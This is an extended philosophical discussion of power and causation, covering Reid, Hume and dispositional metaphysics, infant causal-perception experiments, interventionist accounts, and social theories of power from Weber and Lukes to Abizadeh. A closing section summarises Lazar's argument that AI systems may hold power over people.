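A simple counterfactual does not capture even the acid's unexercised power, as we can show by adapting cases C. B. Martin devised in the 1990s. Suppose a technician stands beside the bottle and will pour in alkali the moment anyone reaches for the zinc. The acid has the power to dissolve zinc now, although zinc would not dissolve if somebody dropped it in. David Lewis answered such cases by changing the conditional to describe what would happen if the thing kept the property on which its power rests. The Humean can then say that this acid would dissolve zinc if it kept its present composition. The case therefore defeats a simple counterfactual account, but it doesn't prove that activity is something beyond what counterfactuals describe.

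Bianchi distinguishes producing something from standing in a causal relation to it. Writing a sentence takes time, and one can speed it up, interrupt it and resume it. The causal relation between two past events, such as an invasion and the declaration of war that followed it, has no duration or speed. Humeans can accept that the writing takes time and describe it as a series of shorter events, each dependent on those before it. The difference shows that we have two notions of causing, but not that the world contains activity beyond such a series.

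The disagreement continues among philosophers who accept that powers exist. Roselli and Austin, in *The dynamical essence of powers*, propose that a power's identity lies in the activity of producing its effects. *Power and activity* (2025) compares theories that treat powers as active with theories that do not, and finds that the active ones have no serious theoretical advantage. It adds that nobody yet has a good model of an active power.

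The Humean view, even if correct, would give Reid no reason to reserve activity for people, because it removes activity from people as well as acids. If "the acid dissolves the zinc" describes only a regular pattern, then so does "the physician moves her hand", as Hume himself held.

### Whether agents and patients divide

Other critics accept that things are active but deny that we can separate what acts from what is acted on. John Heil holds that powers work only in partnership. When salt dissolves in water, the salt contributes as much as the water, and the dissolving belongs to both. R. D. Ingthorsson argues that all causal production is interaction. When one billiard ball strikes another, for example, each changes the other's motion. Oderberg lists several more sceptics, including Neil Williams, who calls the distinction between active and passive "dangerous".

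The acid example supports them. We say that the acid dissolves the zinc, but the zinc also uses up the acid. Each zinc atom gives up electrons to hydrogen ions, so chemists call the zinc a reducing agent and the hydrogen ions an oxidising agent. Perhaps we ordinarily treat the acid as the agent because we can see the zinc disappear but cannot see the change in the liquid.

Kuykendall answers the critics in *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction*, which draws on chemistry and molecular biology. He argues that one widespread type of interaction between distinct things is asymmetrical. Abizadeh, who cites the paper, says that metaphysicians in this debate count a thing as an agent if it changes another thing's kind, structure, causal powers or intrinsic properties. The enzyme lactase seems to fit this description. When it splits a molecule of milk sugar, the sugar becomes two simpler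 sugars, while the enzyme ends as it began and can split another molecule. The interaction is asymmetrical even if, as a critic could reply, the enzyme also changes shape briefly while it holds the sugar, because only the sugar becomes something else. That asymmetry exists in nature, regardless of what we happen to be observing.

Some interactions, such as the enzyme's, therefore have an agent and a patient in this sense, but others, such as the acid's, may not. In *Action, passion, power*, Oderberg (2025) defends a general and real distinction between active and passive powers, which he says contemporary philosophers have largely discarded. He begins by criticising Lowe's account.

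Even if every interaction were mutual, both parties would act, so matter would not be passive. Alvarez and Hyman already concede that nothing, except perhaps God, is purely active or purely passive. Following Harré and Madden, they note that we stress a thing's agency when we mention its inner nature and its passivity when we mention its circumstances. The interaction between the song program and its listeners is also mutual, since each changes the other. Abizadeh says that his theory of the power of intentional agents does not depend on how metaphysicians settle this dispute.

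### Agent causation after Reid

The idea that things themselves cause changes also matters to the free will debate. In *How Does Agent-Causal Power Work?*, Buckareff defines agent-causalism as the thesis that agents, as substances, cause at least some of their decisions. Its defenders follow Reid in holding that a free act comes from the person and not merely from events inside her, such as a desire. Many also follow him in treating persons as exceptions. Roderick Chisholm, for example, said that causation among inanimate things is a relation between events or states of affairs, but that when a person acts, he makes an event happen in his brain, and this event causes his body to move.

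Alvarez and Hyman accept causation by persons but doubt that we cause the events in our brains that move our limbs. They imagine a man in an experiment who raises his arm because he wants those brain events to occur. By raising it, he ensures that they have already occurred, but it doesn't follow that he caused them, since his nervous system did that and he only moved his arm. If so, Hume was wrong to assume that whatever happens first in the nerves must be the immediate effect of a person's power. The account depends on distinguishing what a person does from what parts of her body do. Alvarez and Hyman admit that this boundary is vague, and they cannot say whether contracting a muscle is something the person does or something a part of her body does.

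Timothy O'Connor holds that persons can directly cause the intentions that start their actions. He uses Fred Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, which starts a process, and a structuring cause, which arranges things so that one event can cause another. *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism* illustrates structuring with a doorbell. Whoever presses the button closes the circuit and lets the current ring the bell, but does not generate the current. A person's upbringing and reasons could similarly prepare the way for a decision without producing it. Buckareff examines the theory in light of recent work on causal powers and finds it attractive but untenable.

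Groff objects that most such theories add causation by persons to a world in which nothing else has any power. Causation by persons then looks like an exception made for human beings, and even Chisholm felt the need late in his career to bring it under causation by events. If sugar, water and the sun are causes in their own right, then a person who causes something is one more case of a substance doing so. Human beings differ in having second-order powers, which let them direct their other powers, use them or refrain from using them. On this view, freedom depends on how much the agent determines and does not require a gap in causation.

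An opponent may object that other things could also trigger these second-order powers, which would make our choices as determined as the dissolving of zinc. Groff answers that they would be triggering a power of choosing, so the agent would still decide. This does not rule out determinism, because a determinist can agree that the agent decides and say that earlier causes determine what the agent decides. Groff replies that anyone who says this is denying that people have the kind of powers she describes. The two sides therefore disagree about whether such powers exist, and the example of acid dissolving zinc cannot settle that, because it shows that a substance can cause a change but not that any substance can refrain.

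## Whether the idea of power comes from our own actions

Reid's argument that only beings with wills have active power began with the psychological claim that our only clear conception of power comes from our own voluntary actions. The French philosopher Maine de Biran (1766–1824) made a similar claim about effort. *The perception of causality in infancy* (Saxe and Carey, 2006) quotes him as saying that a being who had never made an effort could see one billiard ball push another along but would have no idea of an efficient cause.

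The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte (1881–1965) thought that we first see objects act on one another in collisions, and only later apply the idea of power to our own actions. Experiments can help decide between this view and the view that the idea comes from our own actions, because the two differ on what infants should understand first. Whether either view would show which things have power is a separate, logical question.

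### Seeing one object push another

In 1946 Michotte published studies of adults who watched simple moving displays. In the best known, one shape moves up to a second and stops, and the second immediately moves off. Trained observers reported seeing the first shape make the second one move, an effect Michotte called launching. They no longer reported it if the pause between the two movements was long enough. The shapes hardly mattered. Observers even saw a wooden ball drive away a circle of light, though they knew no ball could do this. Michotte concluded that an inborn visual mechanism produces the impression automatically, and that every later idea of a cause derives from that impression.

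Hume said that we see nothing connecting the movements of two billiard balls, but Michotte's observers said they saw a connection. However, the wooden ball had no power to move the light, so they cannot have perceived such a power in it. Hume could say that the mind supplies the impression. Adults have watched collisions all their lives, so their reports cannot show whether the impression is inborn or comes from habit.

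Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble therefore tested six-month-olds in 1987, in an experiment that Baillargeon describes in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*. They showed each infant one of two films repeatedly until the infant lost interest. In the first film, a red brick hit a green brick, which moved off at once. In the second, the green brick moved off half a second after being hit. Leslie and Keeble then played each infant the same film backwards. This reversed the order and direction of the movements in both films, but it changed which brick did the pushing only in the first. Infants looked longer at the reversed version of the first film than at that of the second, which suggests that they had seen the red brick as making the green one move.

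Bélanger and Desrochers (2001) obtained the same result for launching in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?* But according to Kominsky and Carey (2024), in *Infants' representations of michottean triggering events*, the infants in that study did not react when the roles were reversed in events where the first object stayed in contact with the second and carried it along. *Detecting Launching* raises the more general possibility that infants tell launching apart from other sequences without perceiving any causation.

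Some later evidence weakens this doubt, because infants distinguish speeds that a collision could produce from speeds that it couldn't. If a ball of mass *m* and speed *v* hits a stationary ball of mass *M* and no energy is lost, the second ball leaves at a speed of 2*mv*/(*m* + *M*). This is less than 2*v*, however light the second ball is. Kominsky and others (2017) showed infants of seven to nine months a launching display in which both objects moved at the same speed. The infants then looked longer if the second object moved three times as fast as the first than if it moved a third as fast. When a delay separated the movements, they treated the two changes alike.

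Adults describe the faster kind of display as triggering, as if contact had released a force inside the second object. Kominsky and Carey found that infants of seven and eight months did not react when the objects in such a display exchanged roles. They suggest that infants begin with several independent patterns of causing. If so, the whole idea of a cause may not develop from a single experience.

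Baillargeon reports that at two and a half months, infants are surprised if a rolling cylinder hits a wheeled toy and the toy stays still, or if the toy moves when nothing has hit it. Infants begin to reach for and pick up objects only at about four or five months, so they cannot have learned to expect this by handling things. But they have strained and kicked since birth, which is all the effort Maine de Biran's theory requires. The expectation could also be a Humean habit, since it concerns only which events follow which.

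### Hidden hands and broken boxes

Other experiments test whether infants expect an agent behind a movement. Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, let forty 12-month-olds handle a beanbag so they would know it could not move itself. A hidden experimenter then repeatedly threw the beanbag over a low wall onto a small stage. In the test, after the beanbag landed, half the infants saw a human arm reach in from one side. They looked for an average of 8.1 seconds when the arm came from the side opposite the beanbag's starting point, and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. The other half saw a toy train roll in, and they looked about equally long whichever side it came from (7.7 and 7.6 seconds).

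Sixteen other 12-month-olds saw a furry puppet appear to jump across the stage by itself and then fly over the wall. These infants showed no reliable preference between the two sides. In another test with the beanbag, forty 10-month-olds looked for 10.5 seconds when the hand came from the wrong side, against 8.4 seconds otherwise. Handling the beanbag beforehand, rather than only looking at it, made no difference.

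The infants apparently expected something to have thrown the beanbag and thought a hand more likely than a train. Saxe and colleagues could not tell whether this was because a hand is the right shape for throwing a beanbag, because infants constantly see hands move things, or because infants of this age also expect hands to pursue goals. Only the last explanation connects causing with intentional agency. *Knowing Who Dunnit* (Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey, 2007), a follow-up study, makes the other two less likely to be the whole explanation. Infants of nine and a half months used the position of a hand or an unfamiliar puppet to predict an object's movement, but not the position of a toy train.

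In *Infants' causal representations of state change events*, Muentener and Carey (2010) asked whether infants also recognise causes of changes other than movement. Eight-month-olds saw a box partly hidden by a screen. An object went behind the screen, and then the box moved, broke into pieces, or changed colour and played music. After many repetitions, the experimenters removed the screen and showed the infants the object either touching the box or stopping two inches short. Infants who had assumed that the object caused the change by touching the box should look longer when the change occurred without contact.

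| What went behind the screen | What happened to the box | Infants | Looking time, no contact | Looking time, contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy train | Moved | 20 | 6.0 s | 4.5 s |
| Toy train | Broke, or changed colour and played music | 40 | 6.9 s | 7.5 s |
| Hand | Broke, or changed colour and played music | 40 | 7.9 s | 6.1 s |
| Hand | Broke at first, but stayed whole in the test | 20 | 5.9 s | 7.9 s |
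| Unfamiliar self-moving object with a face | Broke | 20 | 9.8 s | 6.1 s |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for the train and the broken or musical box. When the box stayed whole, infants looked longer if the hand touched it than if the hand stopped short. If they merely expected hands to touch whatever they approach, they should again have looked longer when the hand stopped short.

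The box always changed after the object went behind the screen, so the infants saw an equally regular succession with the train and the hand. Yet they took only the hand to have caused the breaking. A follower of Hume can answer that the infants had already learned, in eight months of life, what hands do. This answer is harder to give for the unfamiliar object, although it had a face and moved by itself, as people do. Muentener and Carey add that infants did not treat an arm as the cause when it merely flopped down behind the screen, so the arm apparently had to move deliberately.

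These results count against both theories as complete accounts. Michotte cannot easily explain why it matters to infants what kind of thing is moving, or why they recognise causes of breaking so soon after causes of movement. But infants also accept a train as the cause of a box's movement when no agent is in view. This conflicts with the psychologist Jean Piaget's version of the agency theory, according to which infants do not understand causation between lifeless things until near the end of their second year. Muentener and Carey conclude that our idea of a cause does not come only from collisions or only from intentional actions.

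Moreover, the hands in these experiments belonged to other people, whereas Reid and Maine de Biran thought that we learn about power from our own exertions. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) studied three-month-olds, who are too young to pick up objects. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, Li and Carey, 2022) reports that these infants were surprised when an object changed as a person deliberately approached it without touching it. So they have expectations about actions that they cannot yet perform. But no experiment of this kind tests whether an infant draws on its own feeling of effort, so Maine de Biran's claim remains largely untested.

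The way adults describe collisions gives some indirect evidence for his claim. When one object launches another, the second also stops the first, but Saxe and Carey note that in thousands of trials people almost never describe the event this way. The psychologist Peter White thinks this bias is left over from infancy, when we learned about causing by pushing things and feeling their resistance, but he offers no evidence from infants. People may describe the first object as the active one just because they were already watching it move.

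Infants also seem to expect an object that moves by itself to have a source of movement inside it. Kominsky and Carey report that ten-month-olds are surprised when a furry object turns out to be hollow if it has moved by itself, but not if a hand has carried it through the same movement. An inner source of movement need not be a will, and this expectation resembles Harré and Madden's idea of a power that a thing has because of its nature.

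### The feeling of having willed something

Reid said that we are conscious of our exertions and infer our powers from them. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested how reliable the feeling of willing is. Two people used a small board attached to a computer mouse to move a cursor together over a picture of many small objects. About every half minute they had to stop, and each then rated the stop on a scale from having allowed it to happen to having intended it.

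One of the two was secretly working for the experimenters. On some trials, this confederate was told through headphones to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The real participant heard the word "swan" thirty seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Participants claimed more intention when they heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than at the other times, even though the confederate had stopped the cursor. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that we infer that we willed an action when a thought comes shortly before it and matches it, and the action has no other obvious cause.

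The experiment is evidence against the view that we directly perceive our will producing its effects. The participants' sense of having intended the stop depended on the timing of a word, which had nothing to do with who caused the stop. This supports Hume's claim that we do not perceive a connection between willing and moving, but it also casts doubt on his assumption that consciousness never deceives us.

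The experiment counts much less against Reid. The participants really were moving the mouse, so they were not mistaken about exerting themselves. They were asked about intending a stop, not about effort, and they were wrong about which person had produced a joint result. One case in which the feeling misleads also doesn't show that it always does. A straight stick looks bent in water, but we can usually see whether sticks are straight. Even if the feeling of willing were always an inference, it could still be the experience from which people first form the idea of producing something. An idea can come from an experience that misrepresents its object, as Hume himself thought the idea of necessity in bodies did.

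### Causes as means to an end

Some philosophers make agency part of what "cause" means. R. G. Collingwood, in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), describes a practical sense in which the cause of something is whichever of its conditions we can produce or prevent. If a car overturns on a bend, the driver may blame the speed, the road surveyor the slope of the surface, and the manufacturer the design of the car. Each names the condition that he could have changed. G. H. von Wright, in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), proposes more generally that one thing causes another if we could bring about the second by doing the first, or prevent it by suppressing the first.

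Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed this idea in *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993). On their theory, one event causes a distinct event if bringing about the first would be an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the second. To judge whether a means is effective, we ask how probable the second event would be if an agent freely produced the first. This explains why a falling barometer does not cause a storm. Storms are more probable when the barometer reads low, but someone who freely pushed the needle down would not make a storm more likely.

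An obvious objection is that "bringing about" already means causing, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price reply that we don't need a general concept of cause before we can learn what it is to do one thing by doing another. From early childhood we act to get something and find that we succeed, so we can learn what bringing about is from examples, much as we learn what red looks like by being shown red things. Their theory thus depends on the same kind of experience as Reid's, although they do not claim that we perceive a power in the will.

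Menzies and Price compare causation with colour. On one traditional view, a thing is red if it would look red to a normal observer in good light. Redness then belongs to the thing, but we can explain what it is only by mentioning observers. Similarly, they think that causation is a relation between events, but that we understand it through what an agent could do.

Earthquakes present a difficulty because friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no human could have moved the plates. Menzies and Price answer that whenever one event is a means to another, it is so because of intrinsic features of the situation, which we can describe without mentioning causes. If an event we cannot control shares these features with one we can, we may infer that it is a cause too. For example, seismologists can make small models of sliding plates and treat the real plates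 as similar.

Von Wright had already considered a case of this kind, the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He broke the disaster down into smaller connections that people can produce, such as a stone falling on a man's head or a roof collapsing under a weight. This approach works well for the ash and stones but not for whatever made the volcano erupt.

James Woodward objects to the appeal to similarity. A small model may look like a fault in the earth's crust but behave differently, because forces that matter at one scale may not matter at another. So the model must resemble the fault in the features that affect the outcome, and to know which features those are, we must already know something about what causes what. Menzies and Price could reply that scientists learn this by manipulating many other things. That may be how scientists find out about earthquakes, but the friction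 would have caused the earthquake even if it resembled nothing that people can control. Defenders can extend the theory to imaginary agents strong enough to move continents, but then human experience no longer explains what those agents could do.

### Interventions without an agent

Woodward keeps the idea that causes are potential means of changing their effects but removes the agent from it. *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds, roughly, that one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the height of a barometer's needle or whether there is a storm. Let *X* be the supposed cause and *Y* the supposed effect. Something, *I*, must meet four conditions to be an intervention on *X*.

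1. *I* causes a change in *X*.
2. *I* takes over control of *X*, so that *X* no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only by way of *X*.
4. *I* is not correlated with any other cause of *Y* that acts independently of *X*.

In the barometer case, suppose air pressure falls on one day in five, and a storm follows on nine out of ten of those days and on no others. If the barometer works perfectly, a storm follows 90 per cent of low readings and no high ones. Now suppose someone tosses a coin each morning and uses a magnet to fix the needle high or low accordingly. The magnet meets all the conditions because it determines the reading whatever the pressure is, has no effect on the weather except possibly through the needle, and depends on a coin that has nothing to do with the pressure. Storms will now follow about 18 per cent of both low and high readings, since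 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The needle's position makes no difference to how often storms occur, so it does not cause them.

The conditions exclude tests that would give the wrong answer. If someone used a giant machine to lower the air pressure over the whole district, the needle would fall and a storm would often follow. But the machine would affect the storm by a route that bypasses the needle, which violates the third condition. If someone held the needle down only on days when she felt in her ears that the pressure was falling, storms would again follow low readings. This would violate the fourth condition, because her action is correlated with a cause of storms. Neither test would meet the conditions even though both people acted freely.

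An intervention doesn't need anyone to carry it out, either. A loose screw that jams the needle can meet the same conditions as the magnet. Woodward also counts possible interventions that no human being could perform, so he can say that plate movements cause earthquakes without comparing them to anything in a laboratory. The song program fits the definition too. If the company puts a song at the top of the list for listeners chosen at random, and they play it more than other listeners do, the song's position influences what people play.

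Woodward's definition mentions causing in its conditions, so someone who lacked the idea of a cause could not learn it from the definition. He accepts this, because he does not aim to define causation in non-causal terms. The definition is still informative, since we can know that a magnet moves a needle without already knowing whether the needle affects the weather. It is compatible with the view that people first acquire the idea of a cause by acting, but it lets us state what the idea now means without mentioning a human being or a will.

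### From the origin of an idea to what it applies to

How people acquire a concept does not by itself settle what it applies to. We learn what heat is by touching things like bathwater and radiators, but we rightly call stars hot, although nobody could touch one and survive. Likewise, if children learn about power by moving their own limbs, it does not follow that only things with limbs or wills have it, and if they learn about it by watching collisions, it does not follow that minds have none.

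Reid observed that only things that feel can be in pain. This is because feeling is part of what pain is, not because we learn about pain by feeling it. His argument requires willing to be part of power in the same way, and the experiments with infants cannot establish that it is. If anything, the infants who accepted a train as the cause of a box's movement suggest that the earliest idea of causing does not always include a will. But an adult's idea may differ from an infant's, so this does not refute Reid.

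Agency theories of causation make agents part of the meaning of "cause", but they do not show that exercising power requires agency. On Menzies and Price's account, a fire causes water to boil because a free agent could light a fire as a means of boiling water. The fire itself needs no will. If they are right, causation is harder to explain without mentioning agents, but fires, acids and falling stones can still be causes.

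Reid would therefore have to find something in producing a change that Woodward's account omits, and show that only a will can provide it. The ability to refrain is not enough, since it may belong only to a special kind of power. He might say that we can learn from an intervention what depends on what, but never what produces the change. Groff makes a similar complaint, but she counts sugar and water among the things that act. To exclude them, Reid would need a reason to think that a thing's own nature cannot produce a change unless the thing also wills it.

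## Whether power over people requires intention

When sociologists and political theorists write about power, they usually mean power over people, and under some of their best-known definitions, only beings with wills can have it. Acid dissolves zinc without having a will, and a song's place in a list can change what people play without anyone intending it, but these effects don't show that the acid or the list has power over anybody.

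Max Weber (1864–1920), a founder of sociology, defined power as the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out his own will even against resistance. Bertrand Russell, in *Power* (1938), defined it as the production of intended effects. Both definitions exclude the fire, as Hobbes's does in *Leviathan*, and they also exclude the song program if it wills and intends nothing. Weber's and Russell's definitions differ on unused power. A chance can exist before anyone takes it, so by Weber's definition a master who never gives an order may still have power over his servants. Russell's definition, taken literally, covers only power that somebody is using.

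The reference to a will excludes unintended effects. A man who faints in a crowded shop makes the people around him stop and look, but nobody would say he has power over them. The political scientist Robert Dahl left intention out in 1957, when he measured one person's power over another by how far the first can make the second act differently from how he would have acted anyway. Dahl wanted a definition that researchers could apply by observing behaviour. Busch-Jensen (2026), in *Reframing Power*, objects that Dahl never asked whether influence that a person neither wants nor controls counts as that person's power.

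### Effects that nobody intended

Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that people can have power not only by winning open disputes but also by keeping issues off the agenda, or by shaping what others believe and want so that no dispute arises. None of this has to be deliberate. In *Power and Luck* (2005), Lukes and Haglund observe that many writers since Weber and Russell have assumed that power must be intentional, and they offer counterexamples. Investors can put people they have never heard of out of work. Officials may not foresee how the routine procedures they follow will affect people. If power required intended effects, investors could have less power over workers simply by knowing less about them.

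Lukes and Haglund also deny that using power requires a positive act. In their example, the United States showed its power under George W. Bush by not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. An omission counts only if the person or state could have acted and we have some reason to hold them responsible for not acting. Otherwise, we would all be exercising power all the time. Power in this sense may therefore be unintended or never used, but it still belongs to an agent.

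### Aims that nobody chose

In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) held that power relations always have aims, but that these aims need not come from any person's choice or decision. People adopt tactics for local reasons. A headmaster may want quiet corridors, for example, and a doctor may want complete records. The tactics support one another until they form a wider strategy that nobody devised. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault discusses Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them from the central tower. They have to behave as though they are always being watched, so it hardly matters who occupies the tower.

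It is hard to say whose aims these are. If they belong to the headmaster and the doctor, there are subjects after all, each with a modest aim. If they belong to the strategy as a whole, "aim" seems to mean only a result that the tactics together tend to produce. Busch-Jensen argues that Foucault's descriptions depend on an unstated idea of agency, because power must restrict or enable somebody's ability to act. This shows that only agents can be subject to power, but not that only agents can exercise it. Foucault would accept the first claim, since he later wrote that power acts only on free subjects and distinguished it from our capacity to act on things.

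Clarissa Hayward developed a related view in *De-Facing Power* (2000). She treats power as a set of social boundaries, such as laws, rules, norms and identities, that define what each person can do. These boundaries constrain everyone, including the people who gain most from them, so studying power does not require looking for a powerful person behind every constraint.

### The dispute over responsibility

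Hayward and Lukes (2008), in *Nobody to shoot?*, debate cases in which some people are clearly constrained but nobody powerful seems responsible. Their main example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and Black residents of older American cities. Lukes attributes the shortage to power to the extent that identifiable people or institutions could have made a difference. These include landlords who discriminate and officials who break the law, but also officials who could have helped and never noticed the problem. He thinks any part of the shortage that results from many uncoordinated decisions has a structural explanation that does not involve power.

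Hayward answers that this excludes too much. In the twentieth century, industry left these cities and many white families moved to the suburbs, often for lower taxes and better services. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of Black Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed housing. Few people would blame a family for moving. But the moves depended on arrangements that people had made and could change, such as each suburb's right to control its own land and spend its taxes only on its residents. Even people we do blame act under such arrangements. An official who bans blocks of flats in a suburb answers to the suburb's current voters, not to the people who would have rented the flats. She also has to compete with neighbouring towns for investors and wealthy residents.

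Hayward and Lukes both distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns blame, from political responsibility. They agree that people may have a political duty to help change an outcome even if they did nothing wrong. Hayward takes this idea from the philosopher Iris Young, who applied it to outcomes that many people contribute to in ways nobody can trace. In *On power and responsibility* (2006), Hayward judges power relations by whether the people they affect can help reshape them.

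Lukes replies that we can study and change harmful constraints without calling them power. His definition also helps prevent powerful people from escaping responsibility by blaming the system. He says that agents have power only if they could act otherwise, and that someone with no alternative because of social structures merely transmits their effects. This is a two-way power, like Reid's active power, but Lukes uses it to decide whom to hold responsible, not to explain how change is produced.

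Lukes gives the example of two choices made in New Orleans two years after Hurricane Katrina, when rents had nearly doubled. The city housing authority approved the demolition of 4,000 damaged public housing units, and the federal emergency agency announced that it would close its trailer camps. During the flood, senior Pentagon officials had cited the constitution to explain their delay in sending troops, while a sheriff in Michigan sent help without waiting for a formal request. The comparison is imperfect, because sending soldiers raises legal questions that sending food and a rescue team does not. But it supports Lukes's point that people may think a constraint leaves them less choice than it does.

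Neither side's argument about responsibility settles what power is. Lukes points out that a person can be legally responsible for a bankruptcy she did nothing to cause, so responsibility alone does not show that someone had power. Hayward shows that a constraint can be unjust and open to change even when nobody is to blame for it, but one can accept this and still follow Lukes in reserving the word "power" for agents. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues in *Agency and structure* (2008) that explanations that appeal to agents and explanations that appeal to structures can both be true. He thinks the choice between them depends on what we are asking and how we want to assign responsibility. This is plausible for the housing shortage, since Lukes and Hayward hardly disagree about what caused it.

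### Abizadeh's three tests

Abizadeh takes a position between Weber's and Hayward's. He holds that an agent can have and use power without acting intentionally, but that only a being with preferences can have the kind of power he describes. He uses three tests to distinguish its forms.

An agent passes the welcome test if he favours the outcome. The almsgiver who attracted a thief fails it, because he did not want to be robbed. So does an aspiring leader whose order to march causes people to refuse loudly. For power that has not yet been used, the test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. By this version, even the almsgiver has the power to get himself robbed, as the undercover police officer does when he wants to catch a mugger. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he still had it, because he would have got his way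 if he had insisted.

The intentional action test requires the outcome to come about through something the agent does intentionally. The linkage test requires the agent's favourable attitude to the outcome to help explain the intention behind the action. An agent who intends the outcome easily passes both tests, but Abizadeh thinks Russell was wrong to require that intention. He imagines a film producer who uses his control over careers to coerce women into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him, so people on set defer to his artistic judgement. He did not intend this deference, but he likes it, and his liking is part of a general wish to subordinate women that also led to the coercion. Abizadeh therefore counts the deference as an effect of his power. The producer also causes his own imprisonment, but he does not exercise power in doing so, because he neither intended nor wanted it.

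Officials are a harder case for this account. Lukes and Haglund point out that when a judge sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt, her own wants are supposed to be irrelevant. Abizadeh discusses a civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure. He says she exercises power over the people her decisions affect if she favours her decisions taking effect and this helps to explain why she makes them. This condition seems to exclude a magistrate who dislikes her authority and wishes her signature changed nothing. Abizadeh could reply that the magistrate's sense of duty makes her favour her decisions taking effect, all things considered. The reply is reasonable, but it makes "favouring" a very weak requirement.

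Unlike Dahl's definition, the tests don't require the agent to make the decisive difference. Suppose three assassins push a car over a cliff with a victim inside, and any two of them would have been strong enough to do it. The victim would have died without the first assassin's help, so by Dahl's definition the first assassin exercised no power. By Abizadeh's rule, an action helps to cause an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce it. The first and second assassins' pushes form such a set, because they were enough together but the second assassin's push alone was not. The first assassin therefore exercised some power together with the others. The case also shows a limit of measuring influence by what would have happened otherwise, since no assassin individually made a difference to whether the victim died.

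### Wishes that others carry out

Abizadeh's main example of power without action is a mafia godfather whose men know his aims so well that he does not have to give orders. A police officer is building a case against him, and the men kill the officer before the godfather has heard of the threat. The godfather did nothing intentional to bring this about, but the men acted because of what he would want, and if he had wanted something else, they would have done that instead. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power. He also calls it "passive", meaning that it works independently of the agent's intentional actions, not that it is a capacity to be changed, as in Aristotle and Locke.

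Abizadeh argues that the godfather need not be able to punish disobedience, as long as his men believe he can. Abizadeh also describes cases in which the men expect no punishment from the godfather at all. In one, the godfather is a figurehead whose men follow what they take to be his wishes because this helps them work together against rival gangs. In another, the rivals are dead and the godfather is too old to leave his bed, but his men have served him for so long that they cannot imagine doing anything else.

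Abizadeh calls elicitory power structural when it depends on an agent's place in society. He imagines a society in which people notice how light-skinned people want to be treated and treat them that way. A darker-skinned person gets the same treatment by buying and using a skin-lightening cream. She exercises power in doing so, but light-skinned people get this treatment without doing anything, and Abizadeh concludes that they have power too. Structural power can also be equal. If a law guarantees basic health care to everyone who needs it, each person has the structural power to get that care.

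### Whether this is only luck

Brian Barry and Dowding would say that people who get what they want without acting are lucky, not powerful. In Barry's definitions, which Lukes and Haglund quote, luck is how likely someone is to get what she wants if she does nothing, and decisiveness is how much trying would raise her chances. Suppose a factory owner wants low taxes, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the government will keep them low if she does nothing. If lobbying would raise that chance to 95 per cent, her luck is 0.90 and her decisiveness is 0.05. Barry measures her power by how much opposition she could overcome, so she may be very lucky and have little power. He also says that if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

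Dowding adds that luck can be systematic. Governments that want to win the next election avoid harming business, so capitalists often get what they want without asking. He says we can test whether they also have power by seeing whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. Lukes and Haglund object that luck does not explain why governments behave this way. Governments depend on investment, and investors can withhold it through ordinary business decisions, without a political campaign. Lukes and Haglund add that the Scandinavian countries distribute income differently, which suggests that political choices, not fate, determine how much power capitalists have. This is a good reply for investors who can move their money, but it doesn't cover somebody who benefits only because others can move theirs.

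Abizadeh describes a small businessman who cannot leave the district because of his family. Hundreds of other businessmen can, so the government keeps taxes low, and he benefits too. Nothing about him causes the low taxes, but Abizadeh says that he has power because the outcome varies with his preferences. If businesses came to need better-educated workers, he and the others would all want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them. By contrast, someone whose taps always supply clean water benefits without having power, because the taps would still supply water if she came to prefer kombucha.

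The answer works well for the godfather. If he alone changed his mind, his men would act differently, so he is not just lucky. It works less well for the businessman. If he alone came to want higher taxes, the government would still keep them low. The outcome changes with his preferences only when we imagine the other businessmen, whom the government listens to, changing their minds too. Barry could fairly describe him, like Mexico, as lucky to share the interests of the powerful. The distinction between power and luck is clearest when we ask what would happen if only the agent in question wanted something else.

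Abizadeh also rejects the argument that people cannot be responsible for outcomes they did not choose. We often blame people for contempt or indifference they did not choose to feel, because such attitudes reflect their judgements. Somebody with elicitory power may therefore owe an apology or an effort to prevent the outcome, although it may be wrong for the state to punish her. This argument extends responsibility beyond intentional action, but only to beings that can judge and prefer.

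### Computing systems and non-human actors

Lazar (2024) asks in *Automatic Authorities* whether computing systems themselves, and not only the people who use them, can have power over people. He grants that social structures have effects that we would call exercises of power if we could trace them to someone's decision. But he reserves "power over" for a relation between agents, because other concepts can describe how structures affect people's prospects. A computing system can therefore have power over people only if it is an agent in some sense, though Lazar does not think it has to be conscious or morally responsible.

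Lazar says that a system applying rules somebody wrote may be only a tool, in which case the people who put it in place have the power. But if the system has learned its own rules, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers to control, it may exercise power itself. He suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, is able to do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear examples of systems with such power.

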